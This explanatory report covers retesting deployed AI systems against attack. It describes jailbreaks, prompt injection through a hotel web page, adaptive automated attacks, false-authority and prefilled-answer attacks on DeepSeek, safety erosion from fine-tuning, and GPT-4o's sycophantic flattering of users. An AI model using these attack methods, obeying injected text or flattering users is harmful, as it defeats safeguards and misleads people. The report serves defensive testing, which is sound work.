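# How often and how to retest deployed AI systems against attack

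## Why one attack test does not last

To find out whether someone could make an AI system break its rules, developers commonly attack it before release or pay others to do so. The people or programs that attack it are called the red team. Their results describe the system as it was when they tested it. An adversarial retest repeats the test later, on the system users have by then.

### What testers attack

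Operators rarely release a large language model, the program that produces the text, to the public on its own. They give it a system prompt (standing instructions about its role and limits), add safety classifiers (models that screen requests and answers), and often connect it to tools such as a browser and to data sources such as a company's files. The deployed system is the model and all these additions together. OpenAI describes similar layers for its GPT-6 Astra model: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of misuse. A weakness can be in any part or between parts. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most current practice attacks the model and neglects the system around it.

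A museum's chatbot might run a children's treasure hunt with instructions not to give away the answers. It politely refuses a child who asks for an answer, but it may give the answer to a child who asks for a bedtime story in which a guard recites it. Asking for the story is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a whole class of forbidden requests, as this one would be if the same story brought out every answer in the hunt. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that ranks models by the strength of their safeguards, calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

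In a prompt injection, the attack arrives through something the system reads. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent, a system that acts through tools, to choose a hotel. One hotel has hidden a line in its web page telling any AI that reads it to recommend that hotel. The traveller sees nothing odd. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives a workplace example in which an attacker tricks a company's assistant into sharing confidential information by email.

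### Four ways to test

A fixed suite is a stored set of attacks that testers run unchanged against each version of a system. An adaptive attacker, human or program, changes the attack in response to the system's defences. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack by experts. A bug bounty offers to pay outsiders for each valid weakness they report.

In two recent studies, adaptive attacks exposed more failures than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested both kinds on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play, worked in at most 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts per model. A program that used the model's answers to drop unsuccessful approaches and develop the others succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 harmful requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against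 Fable 5. These figures are attack success rates, the share of attempts that achieve their goal within a stated number of tries. *CART* (2026) compares replaying stored attacks, much as an ordinary fixed suite does, with using each result to choose the next test. The adaptive process found more failures on every system that had a baseline for comparison, especially on agents, whose failures may occur in a tool call and never appear in the final answer.

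It is less clear whether human experts find different weaknesses or simply more of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that experts find attacks that automated tools miss, especially those that take several steps or depend on context. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found 63 universal jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4.5 among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, and 385 among 500 expert-guided combinations. But the experts did best in the domains where random search already did well, which suggests that they improved attacks on known weak points. They also used the same techniques, so they had little room to show anything new.

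Bounties bring in people the owner would never have thought to hire, but only within the limits the offer sets. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards in Codex Desktop, but the same model on the ChatGPT website was out of scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that, outside bounty programmes, researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find.

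The costs in the table below are examples, since they depend heavily on the system under attack. Two come from OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6, which included a large automated search, and from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Test | What it finds | What it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Known weaknesses that are still open or have come back | Anything outside the stored set | Computing time and scoring, with little new expert work |
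| Adaptive automated attacker | New wordings that fit this system's defences | Many attacks that need several steps or knowledge of the setting | Franco used an open-weight model on local chips; OpenAI spent over 700,000 chip-hours |
| Hired experts | Multi-step attacks and weak points in context | Whatever the brief excludes or the time does not allow | AISI experts took from 10 minutes to over 7 hours per universal jailbreak |
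| Bug bounty | Ideas from people outside the owner's circle | Parts outside the offer, and finds that nobody reports | $25,000 for the top GPT-5.5 prize, plus staff time to check reports |

### Why a result expires

The most obvious reason a test result does not last is that the system changes. Franco ran matched sets of 15,652 attempts against Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and the success rate rose from 2.72% to 8.19%. Much of the rise came from one-shot persuasion, which went from 0.42% to 7.63%. Yet under adaptive search, the success rate on child-safety requests nearly halved. This mix of results would have been hard to predict from the version number. Franco switched to a newer attacker model between the rounds, so the direction of the overall change is more reliable than its size. The study also did not include the filters and monitoring that operators add in production.

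xAI's update from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 had a similar outcome. Timm and colleagues found that the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to none, while the other four domains had as many as before or more. A team that retested only biology would have recorded a clean improvement. A weakness that an update introduces or brings back is a regression, and it need not appear anywhere near the part that the developer meant to improve.

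Records of old failures also become outdated. OpenAI reports that, on its stored set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt-injection success rates were declining over time. Sometimes a result is outdated almost immediately. The Decoder reported that AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safety system several times, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

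Attackers also improve while a system stays the same. On 17 February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A test that a system passed in January most likely did not include it. Franco replaced the attacker model after some months because it was no longer the strongest available, and real attackers can upgrade too. Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word copies of public attacks to become less effective as developers patch them, while the underlying mechanism keeps working in new forms. A system would then keep passing a fixed suite of the old wordings while still vulnerable to the new forms. This is suite staleness, the loss of a suite's ability to reveal weaknesses as systems and attackers change.

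It is uncertain how much of the danger comes from attackers' learning alone. Measuring it would require attacking the same unchanged system with the old methods and then with the new ones. Franco identifies one such experiment, rerunning Fable 5 under the newer attacker, but has not performed it.

The harm a weakness could do also changes, even when the attack success rate does not. A museum chatbot that leaks a treasure-hunt answer is a nuisance, but if it is later connected to the ticket office's accounts, the same trick might issue refunds. *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks* (Tarre, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built as its models gained access to browsers, connected apps and files, all of which can contain injected instructions. More capable models increase the potential harm even without new connections. AISI found that the length of cyber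 tasks that leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. A jailbreak that once yielded a fragment of attack code could now yield much more. The old test may also target the wrong harm. CSET points out that a tool built to trick an assistant into leaking email is little help in judging whether the assistant might destroy digital infrastructure on its own.

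These causes operate at different speeds. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April. GPT-5.6 had followed by mid-July, and by late September AISI was reporting tests of GPT-6 Astra, the third flagship model in about five months. Single components can change much faster. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier on a seven-day cycle, in which outsiders attack it for four days and its developers then spend three days retraining it on the successful attacks. Attack methods advance in jumps, when someone publishes a new one. Potential harm grows gradually as models become more capable, but suddenly when an operator adds a tool.

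Suppose a team tests on the first day of each quarter, a schedule familiar from penetration testing. It would have first attacked GPT-5.5 69 days after the system card appeared, and could have first tried AISI's February technique 43 days after the announcement. If a classifier changed weekly, the team would have tested about one version in thirteen. If the April release had opened a weakness, the exposure time, meaning the time from when a weakness becomes exploitable until someone finds and closes it, would have been at least 69 days. Monthly testing would shorten these gaps, but some rounds would run when little had changed, and most of the weekly versions would still go untested. This is the case for change triggers, which are kinds of change to the system or its surroundings that call for a retest regardless of the schedule.

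### What a passed test shows

Even if nothing has changed since a system passed its last test, the pass may mean less than it seems to. CSET, drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024, argues that people routinely read too much into such results. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks do not prove that there are none, so red-teaming can measure security but not assure it. CSET calls the result a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, which include who does the testing. Whoever assembles a red team is predicting which harms matter, and the team will share the blind spots of that prediction, so a new team can get a different result from the same system. One remedy CSET suggests is to attack the system both with and without its safeguards, to show how much they contribute. Comparing one exercise with another remains hard, partly because testers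 do not report their work consistently, as Ji and Shea-Blymyer observe in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and from that it estimated that an attacker using its toolkit would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. This is a measurement with the effort stated, so CSET's claim that red-teaming of language models, as then practised, could not give any quantifiable results about risk now looks too strong. But FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the result is "not a certificate of safety". By the usual statistical rule, no success in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations above 100 million, so if the draws were spread evenly, some 300,000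 universal jailbreaks could remain unfound. The test also left out every attack that adapts to a live target, the type that did best in Franco's study.

The value of a pass depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that one round of testing finds a weakness that is present. This probability depends heavily on effort. The two AISI results in the table came from systems released six months apart, and a test that stopped after an hour would have passed the stronger one, although AISI's experts went on to find a universal jailbreak in it. The detection probability also depends on the number of attempts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, which they probably are not, the rate for a single attempt would be about 7%, and a test that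 allowed only one would make the system look far safer than it is.

Tests of Fable 5 produced results that appear to conflict but can all be right. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that government bodies, outside firms and internal teams attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch and found no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI found none either. But Franco obtained 620 harmful answers from the model with cheap automated attacks, and in June 2026 the US government ordered a suspension of access over what Anthropic understood to be a narrow bypass. The tests that Fable 5 passed looked for universal jailbreaks, and narrow ones were always likely to exist. Anthropic had also said at launch that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. A pass is useful to readers only if it is reported with the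 kind of attacker, the effort, the goal and the exact version of the system.

Anyone responsible for a deployed system therefore has to decide when to test again and which testers or tools to use. Each choice limits the other. A fixed suite can run on every release but does not cover new attacks. An expert exercise that takes weeks to arrange cannot keep up with a classifier that changes every seven days. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI both replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

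## Deciding which changes call for a new test

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires a new penetration test after any "significant change". Operators of AI systems need a similar rule, but the size of an edit to an AI system does not reliably predict its effect on security.

Five changes occur inside the deployed system: a new model version, fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task), an edit to the system prompt, an update to a safety classifier, and a new tool or data source. Two more occur outside it: a wider group of users and the publication of a new attack. The evidence that these changes matter is strong for model versions and fine-tuning, fair for prompts and tools, and limited for classifiers and users.

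### New model versions

Whether newer models are harder to attack depends on which ones researchers compare. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 attack methods against 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates fell in newer models. *PandaGuard* (2025) found no steady improvement, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models could do worse than Qwen2.5. *Robustness Over Time* (2023), later extended to newer models, also found that updates did not reliably make models more robust. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did well against jailbreaks but was the worst of three versions at classifying altered text and rejecting false answers.

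An operator installs one particular version, so exceptions to the trend matter more than the trend itself. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) measured an exception in Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An automated search evolved attacks against each generation separately and kept the best one for each combination of strategy, disguise and type of harm. The share of these attacks that drew a harmful answer was 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

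Mitra then replayed each collection of attacks on the other generations. On Gemma 3, attacks evolved against other generations worked only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. An operator who upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and reran the old attacks would have seen the success rate drop from 19% to under 7%, while a fresh search would have shown it rising to 34%. Mitra ran the search only three times per model and treats the pattern as directional. The models also grew from 9 to 31 billion parameters between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, so size may account for some of the difference.

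Old attacks can also carry over completely to a new model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, succeeded V3.2. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 11 May 2026) reports how FAR.AI attacked it through DeepSeek's official API, the interface that customers' software uses. The requests concerned cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused all of them when asked plainly, and the testers then tried three attacks.

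| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for V3.2, unmodified | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt |
| Text planted at the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both of those and the start of the answer |

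The attack that needed the fewest resources worked best, and it is the only one of the three that someone could carry out through an ordinary chat window. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Struppek and colleagues do not state how many requests they used, but it was probably a couple of hundred or more, given the rate of 99.6%. DeepSeek cannot patch the copies that other people already run, so those operators have to add their own defences.

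The two results may differ because Mitra's search tailored each attack to one model and one request, while the DeepSeek jailbreak was a single text that worked with many requests. A new version can still be vulnerable when old attacks fail against it, as NIST, the US standards institute, found when it tested an upgraded Claude model.

An upgrade can also lower a model's resistance to attack through a change users want, such as fewer refusals. This accounts for part of the rise in attack success from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that Fable 5 gave some answer to 56.1% of attack attempts and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Among answered attempts, adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, a modest gap, but one-shot persuasion rose from 0.7% to 9.5%, so fewer refusals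 cannot explain the whole increase. Release notes that describe a less evasive model are nonetheless reason enough to retest.

### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples contain nothing harmful, and later work has mostly confirmed this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused almost every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, one model then complied with 85.7% of harmful requests. Similar fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of a model trained on science questions by only about 10%, so a team that checked whether its model could still do its job might notice little change.

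Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning did comparable harm whether the examples were chosen at random, for high conflict with the safety training or for low conflict. This counts against an earlier explanation that a few conflicting examples cause the damage, which careful screening of the data could then prevent. The fine-tuned model still showed internal signs that a request called for refusal, but its last layers no longer turned them into a refusal. Starting the model's answer with a refusal-style phrase halved the success rate. The researchers tested their own safety-trained models, not commercial products, so the 85.7% shows what can happen rather than what usually does.

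Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built on, and found that safety improved in one family, UltraMedical, and declined in three others. A team also can't assume that a fine-tuning recipe that was safe once will be safe again, because Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the verdict can also depend on the benchmark and the judge, and that automated judges are unreliable when a fine-tuned model gives incoherent answers.

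The retest also has to cover subjects outside the fine-tuning. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which fine-tuning on one narrow task produced misaligned behaviour beyond that task. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a model on loan applications should still test how it responds to questions about weapons.

### System prompts and classifiers

A system prompt edit can change how well attacks work, even though it leaves the model itself unchanged. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared attacks against seven open models in their default state. They then sent the same attacks after adding one of five ordinary system prompts, each of which gave the model a personality trait. One prompt raised the success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. With another model and attack,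 the rate fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one of the five prompts made the attack more successful.

These are small, older models, and the quoted figures are the extremes among many combinations. The variation between attacks may matter more than the extremes. Telling Llama-2-7B to be conscientious raised the success rate by 56 points for one attack and 4 points for another, and left it unchanged for the third, so nobody could have predicted the edit's effect by reading it. Plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, failed under every prompt. A test suite of only plain requests would have caught the collapse that Guo and colleagues describe but missed this effect.

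Prompt edits also reach users without proper review. In three incidents in 2025, users of xAI's Grok on the social network X got an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Classifier updates should matter because retraining changes what the filter blocks, and an attacker needs only one attack that the old filter blocked and the new one lets through. The direct evidence is weak. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals using questions built from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages, and found that refusals changed over time under policies that providers often do not disclose. But it did not attack the systems, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the filter or the model changed.

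### New tools, data sources and users

A new data source can weaken a system even if nobody has tampered with the source. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models harmful requests along with real web pages on the same subject. Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised harmful compliance by an average of 25% over the same requests with no page. The harmful content came from the model, not the page. The effect was strongest when the page was relevant to the request, and models are connected to the web so that they can use relevant pages.

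Delivering the page through a tool call, instead of pasting its text into the request, raised the average harmfulness score from 2.47 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. The difference is small, but it means testing the model with pasted text can understate the risk of the finished agent. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also found lower safety scores once models could retrieve information, and extra safety instructions did not reliably restore them. Prompt injection and the harm an agent could do with the new tool would add to these risks.

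The closest evidence on whether a wider user group calls for a new test concerns language. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared jailbreaks in US English and Mexican Spanish, and its results cast doubt on the assumption that a model's safety in English represents its safety generally. A company that has tested its assistant only in English has not tested it as Spanish speakers will use it. The number and motives of users probably matter too. Employees can lose their jobs for attacking an internal assistant, while anonymous members of the public risk very little and can try many more times.

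A newly published attack can make a system less safe even when the system and its users haven't changed. For example, systems still running DeepSeek-V3.2 became less safe when a jailbreak for the model appeared on social media. Trying such an attack takes minutes, so there is little excuse for waiting until the next scheduled test.

### An update that passed its checks

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed its review.

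OpenAI's stored behaviour tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results were positive, a decision it has since called wrong.

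The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, user reports and internal signals had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users were exposed to the problem for roughly three days before the first fix and five before the rollback was complete.

No attacker was involved in this failure, but it matters for retesting. The update would have passed the same release checks again the next day, because they did not cover the fault. It also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks the combination caused the failure. A retest should therefore attack the system with all its changes in place and include some tests that are not on the developer's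 own list.

OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Unannounced updates are a problem for anyone who builds on a model that another company controls.

### Noticing a change that nobody announced

The simplest protection is to pin the version by requesting a model by a dated name instead of a general one. On 16 February 2024, the general name for GPT-3.5 switched from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version, so customers who used it got a different model without changing their own code. Pinning prevents this, but customers have to trust the provider to keep the pinned model the same. The filters around the model and the hardware and software that run it can also change while the model's name stays the same.

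Checking for drift used to be expensive. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared ChatGPT versions on several benchmarks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that this approach takes thousands of queries and that the versions were openly different. The earlier study therefore showed that behaviour can shift between versions, but not that a provider had secretly changed one. A later project, DailyBench, ran benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

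Newer methods check only whether a model has changed, not how good it is. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from an endpoint (the address where a provider serves a model) and from a trusted copy, then test statistically whether the two sets differ by more than chance. With about ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate across kinds of alteration was 77.4%. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released. Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy, but they can save a set of answers on the day of a security test and compare later answers with those.

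Log-probability tracking is cheaper and more sensitive. Before a model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and test whether the average log probabilities have shifted. In the laboratory, they could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

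Researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That works out at 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrived steadily at that rate, an endpoint would have about a one in five chance of changing in any quarter. The true rate may be higher, since they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. The rate also varied between providers, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

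The main limitation is access to log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for them by finding prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a tiny change in the model can break the tie, which can be detected from the visible answers alone. Finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints they tested.

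All these methods can miss changes that matter for security. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons would not normally react to the letter "x", so a provider could replace that classifier without changing the log probabilities. Tracking refusals on sensitive questions would be more likely to reveal the replacement. Faults that affect only some requests are also harder to detect. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise the test queries and send them to the original model. An alarm shows only that something has changed, so somebody still has to attack the system to learn whether it has become weaker.

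### Sorting changes into tiers

The table below is a judgment based on this evidence, not an established standard. It sorts changes by what they can affect, whatever their size. Each tier includes the tests in the tiers above it, and a change that fits more than one tier gets the most extensive test. The fixed suite should contain plain harmful requests, which expose the damage from fine-tuning, and jailbreaks, which expose the effects of prompt edits.

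| Tier | Changes | Why this much testing |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Changes that cannot affect the model's inputs, outputs, filters, tools or users, such as a new colour for the chat window | An attacker faces the same system |
| Fixed suite only | Rewording the system prompt; routine classifier retraining; publication of a single jailbreak text, once testers have added it to the suite | Unchanged attacks were enough to show the shifts that Park and colleagues found, and a suite is cheap to rerun |
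| Suite plus adaptive attack | New model version, including a minor one; fine-tuning; new data source that outsiders cannot write to; new language; publication of a new attack technique; unexplained change at an endpoint | Old attacks can fail where fresh ones succeed, as on Gemma 3 |
| Full human test | New tool that can send, spend, delete or publish; first exposure of such tools to text from outsiders; opening a staff system to the public; a model with much greater dangerous abilities | Attacks may take several steps and depend on the setting, and a success does more harm |

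Suppose a developer adds one line to an assistant's system prompt, saying that it may now read and answer the user's email. This change calls for a full human test, because anyone who knows the user's address can now send text to the assistant, and the assistant can send out the user's information. The assistant would probably pass the fixed suite, the usual test for a prompt edit, because none of the suite's attacks arrive by email. If the team cannot wait for experts, it could let the assistant read email and draft replies but leave the sending to the user. An adaptive test might be enough for that version, since an attacker would also need the user to send a bad draft.

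The decision is harder when log-probability tracking raises an alarm on a pinned endpoint and the provider gives no explanation. The cause could be a different model or something trivial. One of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected was probably a superficial change in how the system divided text into tokens. The customer should run the suite the same day, but a pass would not be conclusive, for the reason that Gemma 3 illustrates. At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues measured, treating every unexplained alarm as a new model version would add less than one adaptive test per endpoint per year, which most operators of a system worth attacking can probably afford.

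The table works least well for a safety classifier that its developers retrain every week, as in HaloGuard 2.0. Each update needs only the fixed suite, and every one may pass. But after six months of updates, none large enough to call for another adaptive test, the classifier may behave very differently from the version that an adaptive attacker last faced. Comparing each version with the last one that had an adaptive test, instead of with last week's, would make slow drift easier to see. There is no established figure for how many small changes add up to a large one, so the operator also needs a deadline for the next adaptive test, however small the updates have been.

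## What penetration testing and vulnerability records say about intervals

Records of software flaws show how long flaws last, how soon outsiders find them and how many are introduced by changes to the software. This makes them better evidence for how often to retest an AI system than the deadlines for security tests that banks and companies handling card payments have had for years. An operator of an AI system could copy those deadlines, but they show only what rule-makers chose.

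### What the rules require

Under Requirement 11.4 of PCI DSS version 4.0.1, a company must run penetration tests on its internal defences at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to its infrastructure or applications (reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*). The testers can be employees or outsiders, but they must be qualified and organisationally independent. The same rule applies to tests of attacks from outside the network (WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*). If the testers find an exploitable weakness, the company must fix it and repeat the test to check the fix, according to Security Arsenal's *PCI DSS penetration testing requirements (Requirement 11.4)*.

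Many companies also rely on segmentation, the barriers that isolate systems holding card data from the rest of a network. Merchants must test these barriers at least every 12 months. Service providers, which handle card data for other companies, must test them every six months and after any change to their segmentation methods, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*.

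The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial firms. Its most demanding exercise is the threat-led penetration test (TLPT), in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers against live systems. Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires firms that authorities identify to undergo one at least every three years, and lets the authorities shorten or lengthen the interval for a particular firm. The European Commission based its detailed rules for these tests on TIBER-EU, an existing European framework. Guidance on the act from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA's *DORA*, also lists tests of critical systems at least once a year, and further tests after larger changes, incidents or upgrades.

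According to Security Arsenal, SOC 2, an audit standard for companies that look after customers' data, is not explicit about penetration testing, unlike PCI DSS.

### Where the intervals come from

The intervals appear to be conventions. PCI DSS sets a 12-month deadline, though its stated objective is to test "as frequently as needed to address evolving and new attacks and threats". A company that changes its systems every week needs more tests than one that changes them every year, but both have the same deadline.

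In 2018 the PCI Security Standards Council moved service providers from annual to six-monthly segmentation tests. It explained that barriers must remain effective over time, particularly in complex or frequently changing environments. This is a good reason to test more often, but it would support an interval of four or eight months as well as six. DORA's three-year interval also looks like a starting point, since authorities can shorten or lengthen it to suit a firm's risk.

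A conventional deadline is still useful because auditors can check it easily and it makes companies test when they otherwise might not. But a 12-month rule is not evidence that a system stays secure for 12 months after a test.

### Old flaws can survive for years

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied seven and a half years of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They searched old code to find when each flaw first appeared. Of 140 flaws, 87 were already present in the first version they studied, released in May 1998. Half of those 87 took at least 2.6 years to be discovered, although the developers had audited the system's security extensively before the study period began.

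The main reason was that at least 61% of the lines in the last version were unchanged from the first, 14 releases earlier.

The 2.6 years is also an underestimate, because it includes only flaws that somebody found. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the report dates and estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end of the study. That implies about 129 original flaws, and people took more than four years to report half of them.

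Reports of the original flaws became rarer, falling from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. In the model, the average wait for the next report grew from about 20 days to about 42. OpenBSD may have been running out of old flaws, or fewer people may have been looking, since the reports did not record the effort or skill that went into finding them. The decline seems to have lasted. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 flaws. They concluded that OpenBSD and Firefox had both become more secure, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code. The ages of individual flaws are less certain, because they could trace only 38% of the OpenBSD flaws to a single release.

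These records support improving tests more than running them more often. If an audit and two years of public use have not revealed a flaw, another short test by the same people will probably miss it too. A longer test, a different team or a new method would have a better chance of finding it.

### The quiet period after a release

Attackers seem to need time to learn a new program. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers. It measured how long it took for someone to publish the first exploitable flaw in each release, and how long after that for the second. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. In 62% of releases, the first wait was longer than the second, and the median ratio of the first to the second was 1.54.

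By contrast, users report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, when the obvious ones are still there. Clark and colleagues think security flaws differ because finding them depends on familiarity with the software. Once someone has found the first flaw, the same method or tool may find another, and the news may attract other attackers. Windows XP had 28 reported flaws in its first year but 119 in a single year when it was about six years old. More people may also have been looking by then, so familiarity may not explain the whole increase.

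Reused code shortened the quiet period, as the theory predicts. The relative delay before the first flaw was almost twice as long when the flaw was new as when it also affected earlier versions. Since 77% of first flaws also affected earlier versions, attackers were mostly not finding easy mistakes in new code.

The honeymoon effect, as Clark and colleagues named it, is moderate. If people published flaws at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer than the second about half the time, compared with the 62% observed. The 700 releases also shared a lot of code, so they were not independent cases. The data cover only published flaws, so they would not include one that an attacker found in the second week and kept secret.

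Even so, the figures show a problem with testing at launch and then waiting a year. The launch test happens when outsiders know least about the system, and for a typical release the first public flaw would appear more than eight months before the next test. A follow-up test after three months would come before the first public flaw in just over half of releases.

Some releases had no quiet period because they came out with a flaw that was already public. These cases made up about 21% of the flaws carried over from earlier versions, and including them reduced the median wait to 83 days. Running a fixed test suite before release takes little effort and can catch such known flaws.

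### Flaws that arrive with changes

The best evidence for testing after changes comes from fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs until one causes a failure. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for hundreds of open-source projects. In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme (2021) examined 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bug reports and found that 77% of the bugs were regressions, which they could trace to a code change.

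A project that joined OSS-Fuzz usually had two or three new bug reports a day at first, then a steady three or four a week. The first bug reported in a project had a 20% chance of being a regression, but after a few hundred reports the chance was 92%. Continuous testing had removed most of the old bugs, and developers kept adding new ones.

Linux shows a similar pattern. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked at new bugs from 2021 and 2022 in its kernel, the core of the system, and traced about three quarters of them to patches less than a year old.

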